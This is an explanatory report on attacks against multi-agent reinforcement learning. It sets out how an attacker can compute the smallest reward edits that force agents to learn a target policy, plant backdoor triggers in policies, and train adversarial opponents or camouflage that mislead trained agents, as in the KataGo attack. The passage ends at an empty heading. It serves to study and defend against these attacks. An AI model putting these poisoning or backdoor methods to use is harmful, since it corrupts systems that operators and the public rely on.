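# Policy poisoning and deceptive observations in the training of multi-agent reinforcement learning

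## How several agents learn together and what their training relies on

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents act in a shared environment and learn from reward which actions to take. An agent is any program that makes these choices, such as the controller of a robot, vehicle or traffic light, or a player in a game. Training gives each agent a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, list Go, poker, robotics and autonomous driving among the successful applications.

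In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents learn policies from records of their observations, actions and rewards. An attacker can change the learned policies by falsifying these records, or by falsifying what the agents observe while the records are being collected. This is called policy poisoning. Policy manipulation instead uses false observations to steer the actions of a trained policy without changing the policy itself.

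### One step in a warehouse

Two robots fetch parcels in the same warehouse. Robot A's camera and position sensor produce an observation, such as a shelf ahead and the other robot to the left. A's policy turns that observation into an action, such as driving forward. At the same moment, robot B's policy turns B's own observation into an action, without access to A's choice. Both robots move, the warehouse changes, and each robot receives a reward, a number the designers tie to the result they want, such as plus ten for a delivered parcel and minus five for a collision.

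Software then writes an experience record containing the observation or state, the joint action (what both robots did), the rewards, and the state that followed. Training uses thousands of these records to adjust the policies so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The controller's only indication that a collision is bad is the reward of minus five.

### The Markov game, the Q-value and the update rule

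The standard model for this situation is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Zhang and colleagues define it by six ingredients, written (N, S, {Aⁱ}, P, {Rⁱ}, γ):

- N is the set of agents.
- S is the set of states, each a full description of the environment at one moment.
- Aⁱ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from every agent makes a joint action.
- P gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action.
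- Rⁱ is the reward function of agent i, which depends on the state, the joint action and the next state.
- γ (gamma), a number from 0 up to but not including 1, discounts later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value.

In the basic model, every agent observes the whole state. But warehouse robots, for example, have only their own cameras, so each robot's policy has to rely on the history of its own observations.

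Many learning methods estimate a Q-value, the total future reward, discounted by γ, that an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state. Once the estimates are good, the policy is simple: take the action with the highest one. Q-learning, the best-known method, improves the estimates one record at a time:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a the action taken, r the reward received and s′ the next state. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest current estimate among the actions a′ available in s′. The target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is a new estimate based on r and s′. The learning rate α (alpha), a small positive number, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target.

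An example with invented numbers shows how much the update depends on r. Suppose a robot's estimates at a junction are 5 for turning left and 5.5 for turning right, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. It tries left, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in a state whose best action has the value 6. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the estimate for left rises to 5.14 and right stays ahead. If someone changes the reward from 1 to 11 before the update, the target becomes 16.4, the estimate rises to 6.14, and the robot turns left until later records bring the estimate back down. The inflated 6.14 can also serve as the "max" term for every state that leads to the junction, so the false reward spreads to estimates along the routes there.

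Zhang and colleagues note that Q-learning provably converges to the correct values for one agent with finitely many states and actions, under certain conditions on the learning rate α. With several agents, it is no longer obvious what the correct values are.

### Optimum and equilibrium

Suppose the two robots meet at a narrow crossing, where each can yield or push on. The table lists A's reward first and B's second, using the prisoner's dilemma rewards from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026).

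| | B yields | B pushes on |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A pushes on** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B yields, A gets 3 from yielding and 5 from pushing on. If B pushes on, A gets 0 from yielding and 1 from pushing on. Pushing on is therefore a dominant strategy for A, meaning that it is the best action whatever the others do. The same holds for B, so both push on and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had yielded.

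That outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. If either robot alone yielded, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium, because either robot could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by not yielding.

A single agent can compare the payoffs of its actions and choose the largest. With two agents, the payoffs form a grid, and each cell holds one payoff for each agent. A's largest payoff is in the bottom left cell and B's is in the top right, so no cell is best for both. The agents can still aim for a Nash equilibrium, a stable outcome in which neither can do better by changing only its own action. Garrido-Merchán shows that the Nash condition reduces to ordinary optimality when there is only one agent, so equilibrium generalises the single agent's goal. It is a weaker goal, however, because an equilibrium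 can be poor for everyone, as at the crossing, and a game may have several.

Dominance requires much less of the learners than a Nash equilibrium does, because an agent with a dominant strategy doesn't need to predict what the others will do. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to Markov games as the Markov perfect dominant strategy equilibrium. In its strict form, the Q-value of each agent's prescribed action exceeds that of every alternative by at least a fixed margin, in every state, at every time step and against every combination of the others' actions. At most one set of policies can satisfy this condition, so if an attacker can make such an equilibrium appear in the data, reasonable learners will choose its policies.

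### Three ways to train

In offline learning, the agents learn from a fixed dataset and collect no new data. The dataset that Wu and colleagues consider consists of past episodes, each a sequence of records containing the state, the joint action and a reward for every agent. The next state is in the following record. An agent may see only its own actions and rewards, everyone's actions but only its own rewards, or everything. Coverage, meaning how fully the dataset samples the possible combinations of states and joint actions, also matters. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. Two robots with five actions each have 25 joint actions, and ten such robots have almost ten million. When a combination appears in only a few records, one false record strongly affects the average, and an offline learner cannot gather the new experience that might reveal the error.

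Online learners act while they learn. In independent online learning, each agent learns separately from its own experience. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021) gives multi-robot control and urban traffic control as settings where agents must decide without a coordinator. New experience can correct an old error, but the policy also determines what an agent experiences next, so a robot that has learned to avoid an aisle stops collecting data about it.

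Teams often train centrally on a shared reward, one number for the whole group. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes value decomposition networks (VDN), which estimate the team's Q-value as the sum of one value per agent. *QMIX* (2018) replaces the sum with a learned mixing function whose output never falls when an agent's value rises, so each agent can still act alone by picking its own highest-valued action.

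When agents share a reward, "optimum" again has a clear meaning, because they all maximize the same quantity. Every optimal joint policy is then a Nash equilibrium, but Garrido-Merchán points out that a team can also settle into an equilibrium far worse than its optimum.

### Where a record can go wrong

A record passes through several hands between the sensor and the policy update, and an attacker can interfere at each point.

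Training starts with an agent's observations, such as camera images. If an attacker alters an image during training, the policy chooses an action for a scene that does not exist, and the false scene also enters the training record.

Training also relies on an accurate record of each action. Someone who tampers with the command on its way to the wheels can make a robot turn right while the log records "left". The results of turning right are then used to judge turning left. Changing only the logged action has the same effect on learning, and can't be detected from the robot's movements.

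The reward comes next, and the junction example showed what changing one number can do. Rewards are tempting targets for an attacker because they are small and often computed outside the agent, by a sensor or a scoring program.

The transition is the step from one state to the next. An attacker can block an aisle, which changes the actual transition, or write a false next state into the record. With a false record, the update takes its "max" term from a state the robot never reached.

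Finally, training relies on stored data. Offline learners read it from a dataset, while central training of a team usually draws on a replay buffer, which stores recent experience. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how the VDN learner samples whole episodes from this buffer. An attacker with write access to the dataset or buffer can change any field of any record after it is stored, without having been near a robot. Some systems share parameter updates between agents alongside or instead of records, which gives attackers another route.

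An attacker can also disrupt training without false entries. The conference tutorial *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (Radanović, Singla and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an attacker who manipulates the interaction from one who controls an agent. A compromised agent's behaviour affects the states, transitions and rewards that its neighbours experience. The neighbours' records may all be accurate, in which case checking them against sensors would not reveal the attack.

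### Four questions about any attacker

Published attacks differ so much that a success rate is not very informative on its own. They are easier to compare by what the attacker can tamper with, what the attacker knows, what the attacker wants, and what resources the attack requires. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of attacks on agents that have already finished training, classifies attacks by the first three, which also apply to attacks during training with little adjustment.

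An attacker can tamper with one or more of the entry points above. Standen and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know the internals of the target's algorithm, from black-box attackers, who do not, and add attacks that use no information about the target. The attacker may want to disrupt the system, cause a specific action, bring about a specific state, or change an agent's reward. In poisoning, the attacker often wants the victims to learn a particular behaviour, called the target policy.

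Attack cost measures how much the attacker changes. A common version adds up the absolute size of every change to the rewards, so turning a 1 into an 11 and a 3 into a 0 gives a total of 13. This sum is mathematically convenient but only roughly indicates how stealthy an attack is. Changing one reward by 100 gives the same total as changing a hundred rewards by 1, but a simple check for outliers would catch the first far sooner. Analyses of defences often use a limit instead, called the corruption level and written ε (epsilon), which is the share of the training records that an attacker may have altered.

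Wu and colleagues study an attacker who can change only the rewards in a stored dataset. The attacker knows the whole dataset but not the learners' specific algorithm or its internal settings, and aims to make every agent learn a target policy with the smallest total change to the rewards. If any of these assumptions is weakened, for instance by letting the attacker see only half the data, the results no longer apply as they stand.

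### What changes when the learners are a group

When the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent can treat them as part of its environment and faces an ordinary single-agent problem. During joint training, however, each agent's learning changes the environment for the rest, so the values an agent is trying to estimate keep changing. The replay buffer also becomes outdated because, in Garrido-Merchán's account, it holds experience from joint policies that no longer exist. Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to converge under these conditions, but Standen and colleagues report that independent Q-learning still works in practice in a range of environments.

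The coupling can let an attacker change both agents' policies by corrupting only one agent's data. Suppose our two robots get a reward of 4 each if they lift a heavy pallet together. A robot that fetches small parcels gets 3 whatever the other does, and one that tries the pallet alone gets 1. (These are Garrido-Merchán's payoffs for the stag hunt game.) Both robots have learned to lift. An attacker then falsifies B's rewards until B switches to parcels. A's records are untouched and accurate, but they show that lifting now brings 1 while parcels would bring 3, so A switches too.

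The effects of the attack can persist after it stops. Two robots fetching parcels are in a Nash equilibrium because neither gains by going back to the pallet alone. Robot A does better by lifting the pallet only if B turns up more than two thirds of the time, and the same is true for B.

A shared reward spreads an error more directly. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) describes training as shrinking the squared gap between the team's estimated value and a single target, which is the shared reward plus the discounted best team value in the next state. Adding 10 to the reward in one record raises that target by 10. Under VDN the team value is a plain sum, so the correction pushes every agent's value up equally, including those of agents uninvolved in the event. In QMIX the mixing function weights the push differently for each agent, but the weight can't be negative, only zero or positive, so no agent's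 value is pushed in the opposite direction to offset the error.

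## How policy poisoning differs from policy manipulation

Policy poisoning and policy manipulation differ in how the agents behave once the attacker has left and everything they perceive and record is accurate. After policy poisoning they still behave wrongly, whereas after policy manipulation they behave properly again.

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. On the true screen s, the trained policy π picks the action π(s), say "up". In policy manipulation, an attacker alters some pixels so that the agent perceives a different screen, ŝ, and the policy picks π(ŝ), which may be "down". The attack doesn't change π, so restoring the pixels restores the right move. In policy poisoning, the attacker alters the training data,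 which changes π itself, and the paddle then goes the wrong way even when the screen is accurate.

A defender can stop policy manipulation just by cutting off the false input, but has to retrain or replace a poisoned policy, because removing the false records from the dataset doesn't change a policy that has already learned from them.

### Two terms with unsettled meanings

Ma and colleagues explain that policy poisoning is named after its goal, which is to make the learner adopt a target policy. Their attacker does this by editing rewards in a stored dataset, changing them as little as possible. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in "The Faults in Our π*s", a survey of attacks on reinforcement learning, use "poisoning" more broadly for any tampering with training data, such as labelling spam as harmless so that a retrained spam filter gets worse. In many attacks on agents, the attacker similarly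 wants a bad policy and doesn't care which one. This report counts those attacks as policy poisoning too.

The term "manipulation" causes more confusion. Behzadan and Munir use "policy manipulation" for an attack during training in which false observations lead a learner to adopt the attacker's policy, which counts as poisoning under the persistence test. But in the same survey, "test-time manipulation" refers to manipulation of policies that have finished training, which is the sense used here. When comparing papers, it is safer to check when the attacker acts and whether the victim is still learning than to rely on the name of the attack.

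### Opponents that make a trained agent fail

In a shared environment, an attacker can manipulate a victim without access to its camera or software, because the attacker's own body is part of what the victim observes. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this in games between simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained through self-play, meaning against earlier versions of its opponent, for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy, which made beating it an ordinary single-agent learning problem, and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps with a reward only for winning. The new blocker could observe the runner's actions but had no access to its network.

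The resulting blocker never stands up. It crumples to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. This blocker wins 86% of games, while the normal one wins 47%.

Gleave and colleagues then tested whether the runner fails because of what it observes. They replaced its observation of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, but it did worse than before against the normal blocker, which now won 78%. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behavior alone doesn't explain the result. The adversary had learned particular postures that the runner's policy responds to badly. This is a clear case of manipulation because the runner performs normally again when the normal blocker returns.

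The effect was weaker in other games. In humanoid sumo, where an adversary that falls over loses at once, the adversaries learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim usually toppled while trying to tackle the adversary, but against two other victims the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. Adversaries also won much less often when the sumo wrestlers had simpler, four-legged bodies, which gave the attacker fewer joint positions to use to mislead the victim.

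*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) shows that strong victims are vulnerable too. The researchers attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. With less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, they trained an adversary that won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. The adversary plays poorly enough to lose to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into letting a large group of stones that forms a closed loop be captured. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position, but couldn't read its weights.

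Human experts can learn this trick and use it to beat several superhuman Go programs. This shows a limit of the persistence test, which covers behaviour but not weaknesses. KataGo plays as well as ever once the adversary is gone, but the next adversary can exploit the same blind spot. Nobody planted the blind spot, which arose in ordinary training before the first adversary appeared.

Removing such a blind spot has proved difficult. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested versions of KataGo that had trained on positions from the attack. The original adversary never beat them, but after further training with 8% of the computation spent on the defence, it won 92% of games. Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training the victim and training the adversary for nine rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the victim's training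 computation, then beat the final victim in 81% of games, although it needed much more training against victims that searched further ahead. Switching to a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either.

More recent papers assume a more limited attacker. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker sees what the victim observes but can't modify the victim's observations, actions, rewards or internal workings. The attacker can influence the victim, which is fixed, only through its own actions. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) restricts the attacker's view instead. The attacker controls a team of prey fleeing from a trained team of predators, and often can't see all the predators. Ma, Dai and colleagues call this "action manipulation" because the attacker works through the actions of the agents it controls. The predators' performance fell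 to between 52% and 59% of its baseline, depending on what limited the attacker's view.

That drop is weaker evidence of manipulation than the runner's falls. The baseline prey moved at a fixed speed and direction, changing course only after collisions, whereas the trained prey raced to the edge of the map and dodged. The attack worked even when the prey couldn't see the predators. Some of the drop may therefore have occurred because the prey were better at escaping, not because the predators were misled. An experiment like the one with the blinded runner would help separate these two explanations.

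Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, go further and use bystanders that take no part in the victims' task. They report that these bystanders cut the win rates of fixed victims by 87% to 96% on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, and by 80% and 40% in two driving simulations. The same doubt applies here, because the bystanders' training reward counts damage and delay to the victims as success, so they may have learned to get in the way as well as to mislead.

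### Camouflage

An attacker can also change how objects look instead of changing its own movements. In *Camouflage Adversarial Attacks on Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Lu, Liu and colleagues study attackers who alter the appearance of objects but not the objects themselves. In one of their examples, the attacker makes a worthless object look valuable so that enemy robots waste resources attacking it.

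In their model, an object has a true status X and an appearance Y. Normally Y = X, but the attacker substitutes Y = g(X), where g is the disguise. Agent i then perceives hᵢ(Y), where hᵢ describes how that agent observes the world. Every agent looks at the same Y, so their mistakes are the same or related. This restricts the attacker, because a disguise that ruins one agent's choice may be harmless to an agent elsewhere.

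Lu and colleagues measured how much this restriction weakens the attacker by comparing camouflage with an attack that can feed each victim its own false state. The victims had already learned their best policies, which the attacker knew. In the first game, two victims move around a ring of three positions, and the attacker makes the ring look rotated, so that each victim takes an action suited to a position it isn't in. The other two games use small boards with fixed attackers that the victims should avoid. The table gives the victims' total reward under attack as a share of their reward without an attack.

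| Game | Same disguise for all victims | Separate deception of each victim |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, 2 victims | 34.4% | 33.1% |
| 2 × 2 board, 2 victims | 47.3% | 43.6% |
| 3 × 3 board, 3 victims | 39.0% | 16.7% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that camouflage can rival separate deception. That holds for the two smaller games, but on the larger board separate deception left the victims with less than half as much reward as camouflage did. Their theorem helps explain this gap, which it bounds by how much better off each victim is when it sees the lie that is worst for another victim than when it sees the lie that is worst for itself. This difference can be large when the victims are in different situations. All three games are tiny, so it's hard to say how camouflage would compare in a realistic environment.

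### Seven false rewards

When the deception ends, these victims return to their good policies. A learner that has received false rewards may not. In an invented example, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions A and B, which it correctly values at 1 and 0.5. With a learning rate α of 0.1 and no future reward to consider, the update rule simplifies to Q ← Q + 0.1 × (r − Q).

An attacker now reports a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes A. Each false zero removes a tenth of the current estimate, which falls to 0.900, 0.810, 0.729, 0.656, 0.590, 0.531 and, after the seventh update, 0.478. That is below 0.5, so the agent switches to B, and the attacker leaves.

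The agent recovers only if it tries A again. A purely greedy learner, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, never does, so it collects its true 0.5 from B indefinitely and the estimate for A stays at 0.478. Most online learners, however, explore by occasionally taking a random action. If this agent does so on one step in ten, it tries A about once every twenty steps. The first true reward of 1 lifts the estimate to 0.478 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.478) = 0.530, and the agent returns to A. A longer attack takes longer to undo. After fourteen false zeros the estimate is 0.229, and the agent needs five true rewards before A is ahead again.

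Poisoning therefore lasts until the learner collects experience that corrects it. An offline learner collects no new experience, so its error remains until someone repairs the dataset and retrains the learner.

With two agents, even accurate new experience may not undo the poisoning. Suppose both agents get 1 if both choose A, 0.5 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. They start out choosing A. The attacker gives each of them seven false rewards of 0, both switch to B, and the attack stops. One agent then explores A while the other stays with B. It receives a true reward of 0, so its estimate for A falls from 0.478 to 0.430.

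One accurate record repaired the damage in the single-agent case, but here an accurate record makes it worse. If each agent takes A on 5% of steps through exploration, its partner is choosing B on 95% of those steps. On average A earns 0.05 and B earns 0.475, so both agents have good reason to stay with B. To switch to A, they would have to try it on the same step, which happens once in 400 steps, before their failed attempts had pushed their estimates for A too low. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, as fetching parcels was for the two robots in the pallet example.

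### Deceptive observations during training

The distinction is less clear when an attacker deceives an agent that is still learning, because the agent also stores the false observations in its experience records. Whether the attack counts as poisoning depends on what the agent learns from those records.

Lu and colleagues also studied camouflage during training. Two agents learn to move around a ring over seven time steps, and at one of those steps the attacker disguises their positions. The environment still bases rewards on the agents' true positions, but the agents attribute those rewards to the positions they believe they are in. Lu and colleagues then evaluated the learned policies without an attack. For one starting state, the expected reward was about 28.5% lower than under the correct policies. This was poisoning because the harm continued after the deception ended, even though the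 attacker never changed a reward.

They also analysed a disguise that swaps the appearance of states in the same way at every step of training. They prove that the agent then learns the correct values but attaches them to the wrong states, so it behaves well while the attack continues. If someone swaps the signs on two warehouse aisles before a robot starts training, the robot learns what to do in each aisle under the wrong name. It makes no mistakes as long as the signs stay swapped, but starts to go wrong in both aisles when the attacker puts them back. A defender who watched the robot only during the attack would see nothing wrong, so the persistence test has to examine behaviour under accurate observations.

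Deceiving a learner doesn't always poison it, though. In an experiment that Behzadan and Munir describe in their survey, single agents learning two video games received altered images with a fixed probability at each step. When that probability was 20% or 40%, their scores fell and then recovered to the normal level while the attack continued, but at 80% or 100% they did not recover.

### A peer that shapes what the victim learns

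The blocker that lies on the ground manipulates a runner whose policy is frozen. If the runner keeps learning, the same behaviour can poison it. As a defence, Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against only the adversary. The adversary's win rate dropped to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the normal blocker. This failure persisted after the adversary was gone, even though every record the runner had learned from was accurate.

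*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) expresses the same boundary mathematically. In its version of an adversarial policy attack, the adversary minimises the reward of a fixed victim. Its version of adversarial training differs only in that the victim simultaneously learns to maximise its own reward. In both, the adversary's behaviour must also be a best response to some policy, which rules out pure sabotage.

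Training with a hostile peer can help or harm a learner, depending partly on how much of its experience involves that peer. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner against a random mix of the adversary and the normal blocker, it learned to resist the adversary and kept most of its skill, although the normal blocker's win rate rose from just under half to 57%. Tseng and colleagues had their Go programs play only 18% of training games against the adversary, to preserve their general strength. An attacker who wants to poison a learner through a peer would prefer that the victim train almost entirely with that peer.

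### Backdoors

A backdoor attack combines poisoning and manipulation. The attacker first poisons training so that the policy contains a hidden response, such as making a robot stop whenever it sees a yellow sticker. Later, the attacker manipulates the finished policy by showing the robot the sticker.

The persistence test is misleading if one only watches the robot at work. With the attacker gone and no stickers in sight, the backdoored robot delivers parcels normally, as a manipulated robot would after the attack. But its policy still differs from the one clean training would have produced, and a yellow sticker will stop it, even if someone puts the sticker up by accident. For a backdoor, the test must therefore cover how the policy responds to observations that may never occur in normal use.

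## What theory shows about altering a stored dataset

Because a stored dataset stays fixed, an attacker has time to work out which policy a learner would learn after any set of edits, and then choose the smallest edits that produce the target policy. Researchers have solved this problem for learners that keep a table of values for a limited number of states and actions.

### The smallest change that misleads one learner

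Ma and colleagues study the problem for a single agent. The victim first builds a model of its environment from the dataset, using the average recorded reward for each action in each state and the share of times each next state followed. It then computes the best policy for that model. The attacker knows the dataset and the learning procedure, and changes only the rewards.

Searching for the smallest set of changes by trial and error would be slow, because each attempt means solving the victim's learning problem again. Ma and colleagues instead write down what the victim's Q-values must look like if the attack has worked. For every state s and action a,

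Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, π†(s′))

Here R and P are the victim's estimates of rewards and transitions, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and π†(s′) is the target action in s′. Q-learning would use the highest-valued action in s′ at this point. The target action can take its place because a second condition makes it the highest-valued action everywhere:

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ι, for every state s and every other action a

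The margin ι is a small positive number that rules out ties. Both conditions are linear, meaning they only add up rewards and Q-values multiplied by fixed numbers. If the size of an attack is measured by the sum of the absolute changes, finding the smallest attack is therefore a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently.

Their smallest example has two states and two actions, staying put or moving to the other state. Staying gives a reward of 1 and moving gives 0. With γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while moving once and then staying forever is worth 9. The dataset holds one record for each of the four state-action pairs. The attacker wants the agent to move at every step, and wants moving to look better than staying by a margin of 1. Swapping the rewards in the dataset achieves this, because moving forever then appears to be worth 10, and staying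 once before moving forever appears to be worth 9. The attacker changes four rewards by 1 each, for a total change of 4, and the agent will receive 0 instead of 1 at every step.

Ma and colleagues prove that such an attack exists for any target policy, provided that every action appears at least once in every state and that rewards have no upper or lower limit. The proof solves the first equation for the rewards. Any table of Q-values corresponds to exactly one set of rewards, so the attacker can choose a table in which the target actions have the highest values and calculate the rewards that produce it.

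They also bound the cost. Let Δ be the largest amount, over all states, by which the target action falls short of the margin in the clean data. Then

½ (1 − γ) Δ Nmin ≤ attack cost ≤ ½ (1 + γ) Δ T

where Nmin is the smallest number of records for any state and action, and T is the size of the dataset. In the two-state example Δ is 10 − 9 + 1 = 2, which gives bounds of 0.1 and 7.6 around the actual cost of 4. These bounds are wide, but an attacker can calculate them before solving anything. They rise with the amount of data because the victim uses averages. Shifting the average of N rewards by some amount d takes a total change of at least N × d.

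The lower bound is close to zero when γ is close to 1, because an agent may be able to collect the same false reward repeatedly. In one experiment, an agent crosses a grid to a goal square, losing 1 point on most squares and 10 on a few grey ones. The attacker wants it to take a shortcut through two grey squares. To minimise the sum of the changes, the attacker makes a single edit, adding 3.27 to the reward for "go up" at the goal. The agent stays at the goal once it arrives, so it expects to collect this bonus at every later step, which makes getting there sooner seem worth two penalties of 10. Every record along the shortcut is accurate, so a defender who checked only those records would miss the attack.

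How an attacker measures the total size of its changes affects how widely it spreads them. Ma and colleagues also attacked a simulated vehicle that learned from 400 records and normally drove to a fixed point. Minimising the sum of the changes altered only 10 of the 400 rewards. Minimising the square root of the sum of squared changes, which penalises large edits more heavily, spread very small changes over the dataset. Both attacks sent the vehicle to the destination the attacker chose.

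### Making the target dominant for several learners

With several learners, there is usually no single optimal policy for an attacker to target, so Wu and colleagues instead make each target action dominant, meaning that it is the learner's best choice whatever the others do. They assume only that learners avoid any action that is worse than another whatever the others do.

In a game with one state and one step, the learners first average the recorded rewards for every joint action, which gives them an estimated payoff table. For each agent i, the attacker needs

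Rᵢ(target action, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Rᵢ(other action, a₋ᵢ) + ι

for every other action open to agent i and every combination a₋ᵢ of the remaining agents' actions. A linear program then finds the smallest total change to the recorded rewards that satisfies all these inequalities and keeps every reward within its permitted range, from −b to b.

Wu and colleagues use the following game, in which agent A chooses a row and agent B a column. A's reward comes first.

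| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays 1** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A plays 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Action 1 is already dominant for both agents, so an attacker whose target is (1, 1) doesn't need to change anything. Attacking each agent separately, as if it were alone, would require more changes. Without B's actions, A's data contain rewards of 3 and 1 for action 1, and 2 and 0 for action 2. If the 1s and 2s are much more common than the 3s and 0s, action 2 looks better, so the attacker has to change the data to make sure that A picks action 1.

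Suppose the target is (2, 2), the margin is 0.1 and the dataset has one record per joint action. Whichever action B takes, A earns 1 less from action 2 than from action 1, and the attacker must make action 2 appear to earn A 0.1 more. That takes a change of 1.1 in A's recorded rewards for each of B's two actions. The same holds for B, so the total change is 4 × 1.1 = 4.4. Both agents then play action 2 and earn 0, although they could have earned 3 each.

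The attacker can spend the 4.4 in different ways. Raising the rewards for action 2 makes the outcome (2, 2) appear to pay 1.1 each, and the agents may notice after training that they earn less than the data promised. Lowering the rewards for action 1 instead gives this table:

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays 1** | 1.9, 1.9 | −0.1, 2 |
| **A plays 2** | 2, −0.1 | 0, 0 |

The estimated game is now a prisoner's dilemma like the one at the warehouse crossing. The attacker has not changed the rewards for (2, 2), so the agents expect 0 and receive 0. Their experience after training contradicts the false records only if one of them tries action 1.

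An attacker could change the rewards less by making (2, 2) only a Nash equilibrium. A then has to prefer action 2 only when B plays 2, and B only when A plays 2, which halves the total change in rewards to 2.2. For example, the attacker can raise both rewards for (2, 2) from 0 to 1.1. But (1, 1) is still an equilibrium, and it gives each agent 3. In this estimated game, action 2 is better for A only if B plays 2 more than 10 times out of 11. Learners that look for an equilibrium may well settle on (1, 1), so the smaller attack doesn't guarantee (2, 2), whereas the larger one makes it the only equilibrium.

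For games with several steps, Wu and colleagues constrain Q-values instead of immediate rewards, working backwards from the last step. The Q-value at the last step is the reward. At each earlier step, it is the reward plus the expected value of following the target policy from the next state. The problem remains a linear program because the target policy fixes the agents' later actions. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the method as an attack on cooperative agents, but the proofs also cover agents with conflicting interests.

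### Learners that allow for uncertainty

Many offline learners allow for the true reward to lie anywhere within a distance ρ (rho) of the average, where ρ shrinks as the number of records N grows, typically in proportion to 1/√N. Because the attacker may not know how a particular learner uses this range, Wu and colleagues make the target dominant in every game that is plausible given the poisoned data. The lowest plausible value of the target action must exceed the highest plausible value of each alternative by ι, which adds 2ρ to every gap the attacker has to close.

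Suppose that the small game has 25 records per joint action, that ρ = 1/√25 = 0.2, and that the limits on rewards are too far away to constrain the attacker. Each gap grows from 1.1 to 1.5, and the attacker has to shift 25 records to close it, so the total change to the rewards is 4 × 25 × 1.5 = 150. With 100 records per joint action, ρ falls to 0.1 and the total change rises to 4 × 100 × 1.3 = 520. More data therefore requires a larger total change, but a slightly smaller one to each altered record. If the joint actions have different numbers of records, the attacker can reduce the total change by editing the rarer ones.

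Too much uncertainty can make the attack impossible, because the plausible ranges become too wide to separate within the limits on rewards. Wu and colleagues prove that an attack exists if ι ≤ 2b − (H + 1)ρ, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The uncertainty ρ is multiplied by H + 1 because uncertainty about later steps adds to uncertainty about earlier ones.

This condition can require a lot of data. One example is a game with two robots, five actions each, 100 states, 10 steps, rewards between −1 and 1, a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance that the plausible ranges are wrong. With the standard formula for ρ that Wu and colleagues use, the condition requires about 1,760 records of every joint action in every state at every step, or 44 million in all. An attack may still work with fewer, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the guarantee applies most clearly to datasets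 that are very large compared with the game.

### Why the attacker needs coverage

The dominance attack requires full coverage, meaning at least one record of every joint action in every state at every step, because an attacker who only edits rewards can't add missing records. If the dataset had no record of A playing 1 while B plays 2, a learner could assign A a high reward for that combination, and action 2 would no longer look dominant for A. Wu and colleagues prove that whenever a combination is missing, the attack is impossible against some learners.

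Full coverage becomes unrealistic as the group grows. For ten robots with five actions each, the attacker would need records of almost ten million joint actions in every state. Making one action dominant for a single robot then involves about 7.8 million (4 × 5⁹) comparisons per state and step.

The cost can grow just as quickly. For a game with one step, it lies between NminΔ and NmaxΔ, where Δ is now the sum of all the gaps that the attacker has to close, and Nmin and Nmax are the smallest and largest numbers of records for any joint action. In the small game, both numbers are 1 and Δ is 4.4, so the cost is exactly 4.4. Wu and colleagues also construct a worst case, in which every target action earns the minimum reward −b and every alternative earns the maximum b. With n agents and A actions each, the attacker then has to close n × Aⁿ⁻¹ gaps of size 2b + 2ρ + ι in every state at every step.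 Two agents with two actions each give 4 such gaps, and the ten robots give 19.5 million.

The worst case requires such large changes to the data because the attack assumes so little about the learners. If the target is already dominant, the attacker doesn't need to change anything. Most games fall between these extremes, and for games with several steps the general lower bound on the changes needed covers only the last step, so an attacker may need to change much less than the worst case suggests.

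### Faking the only equilibrium of a zero-sum game

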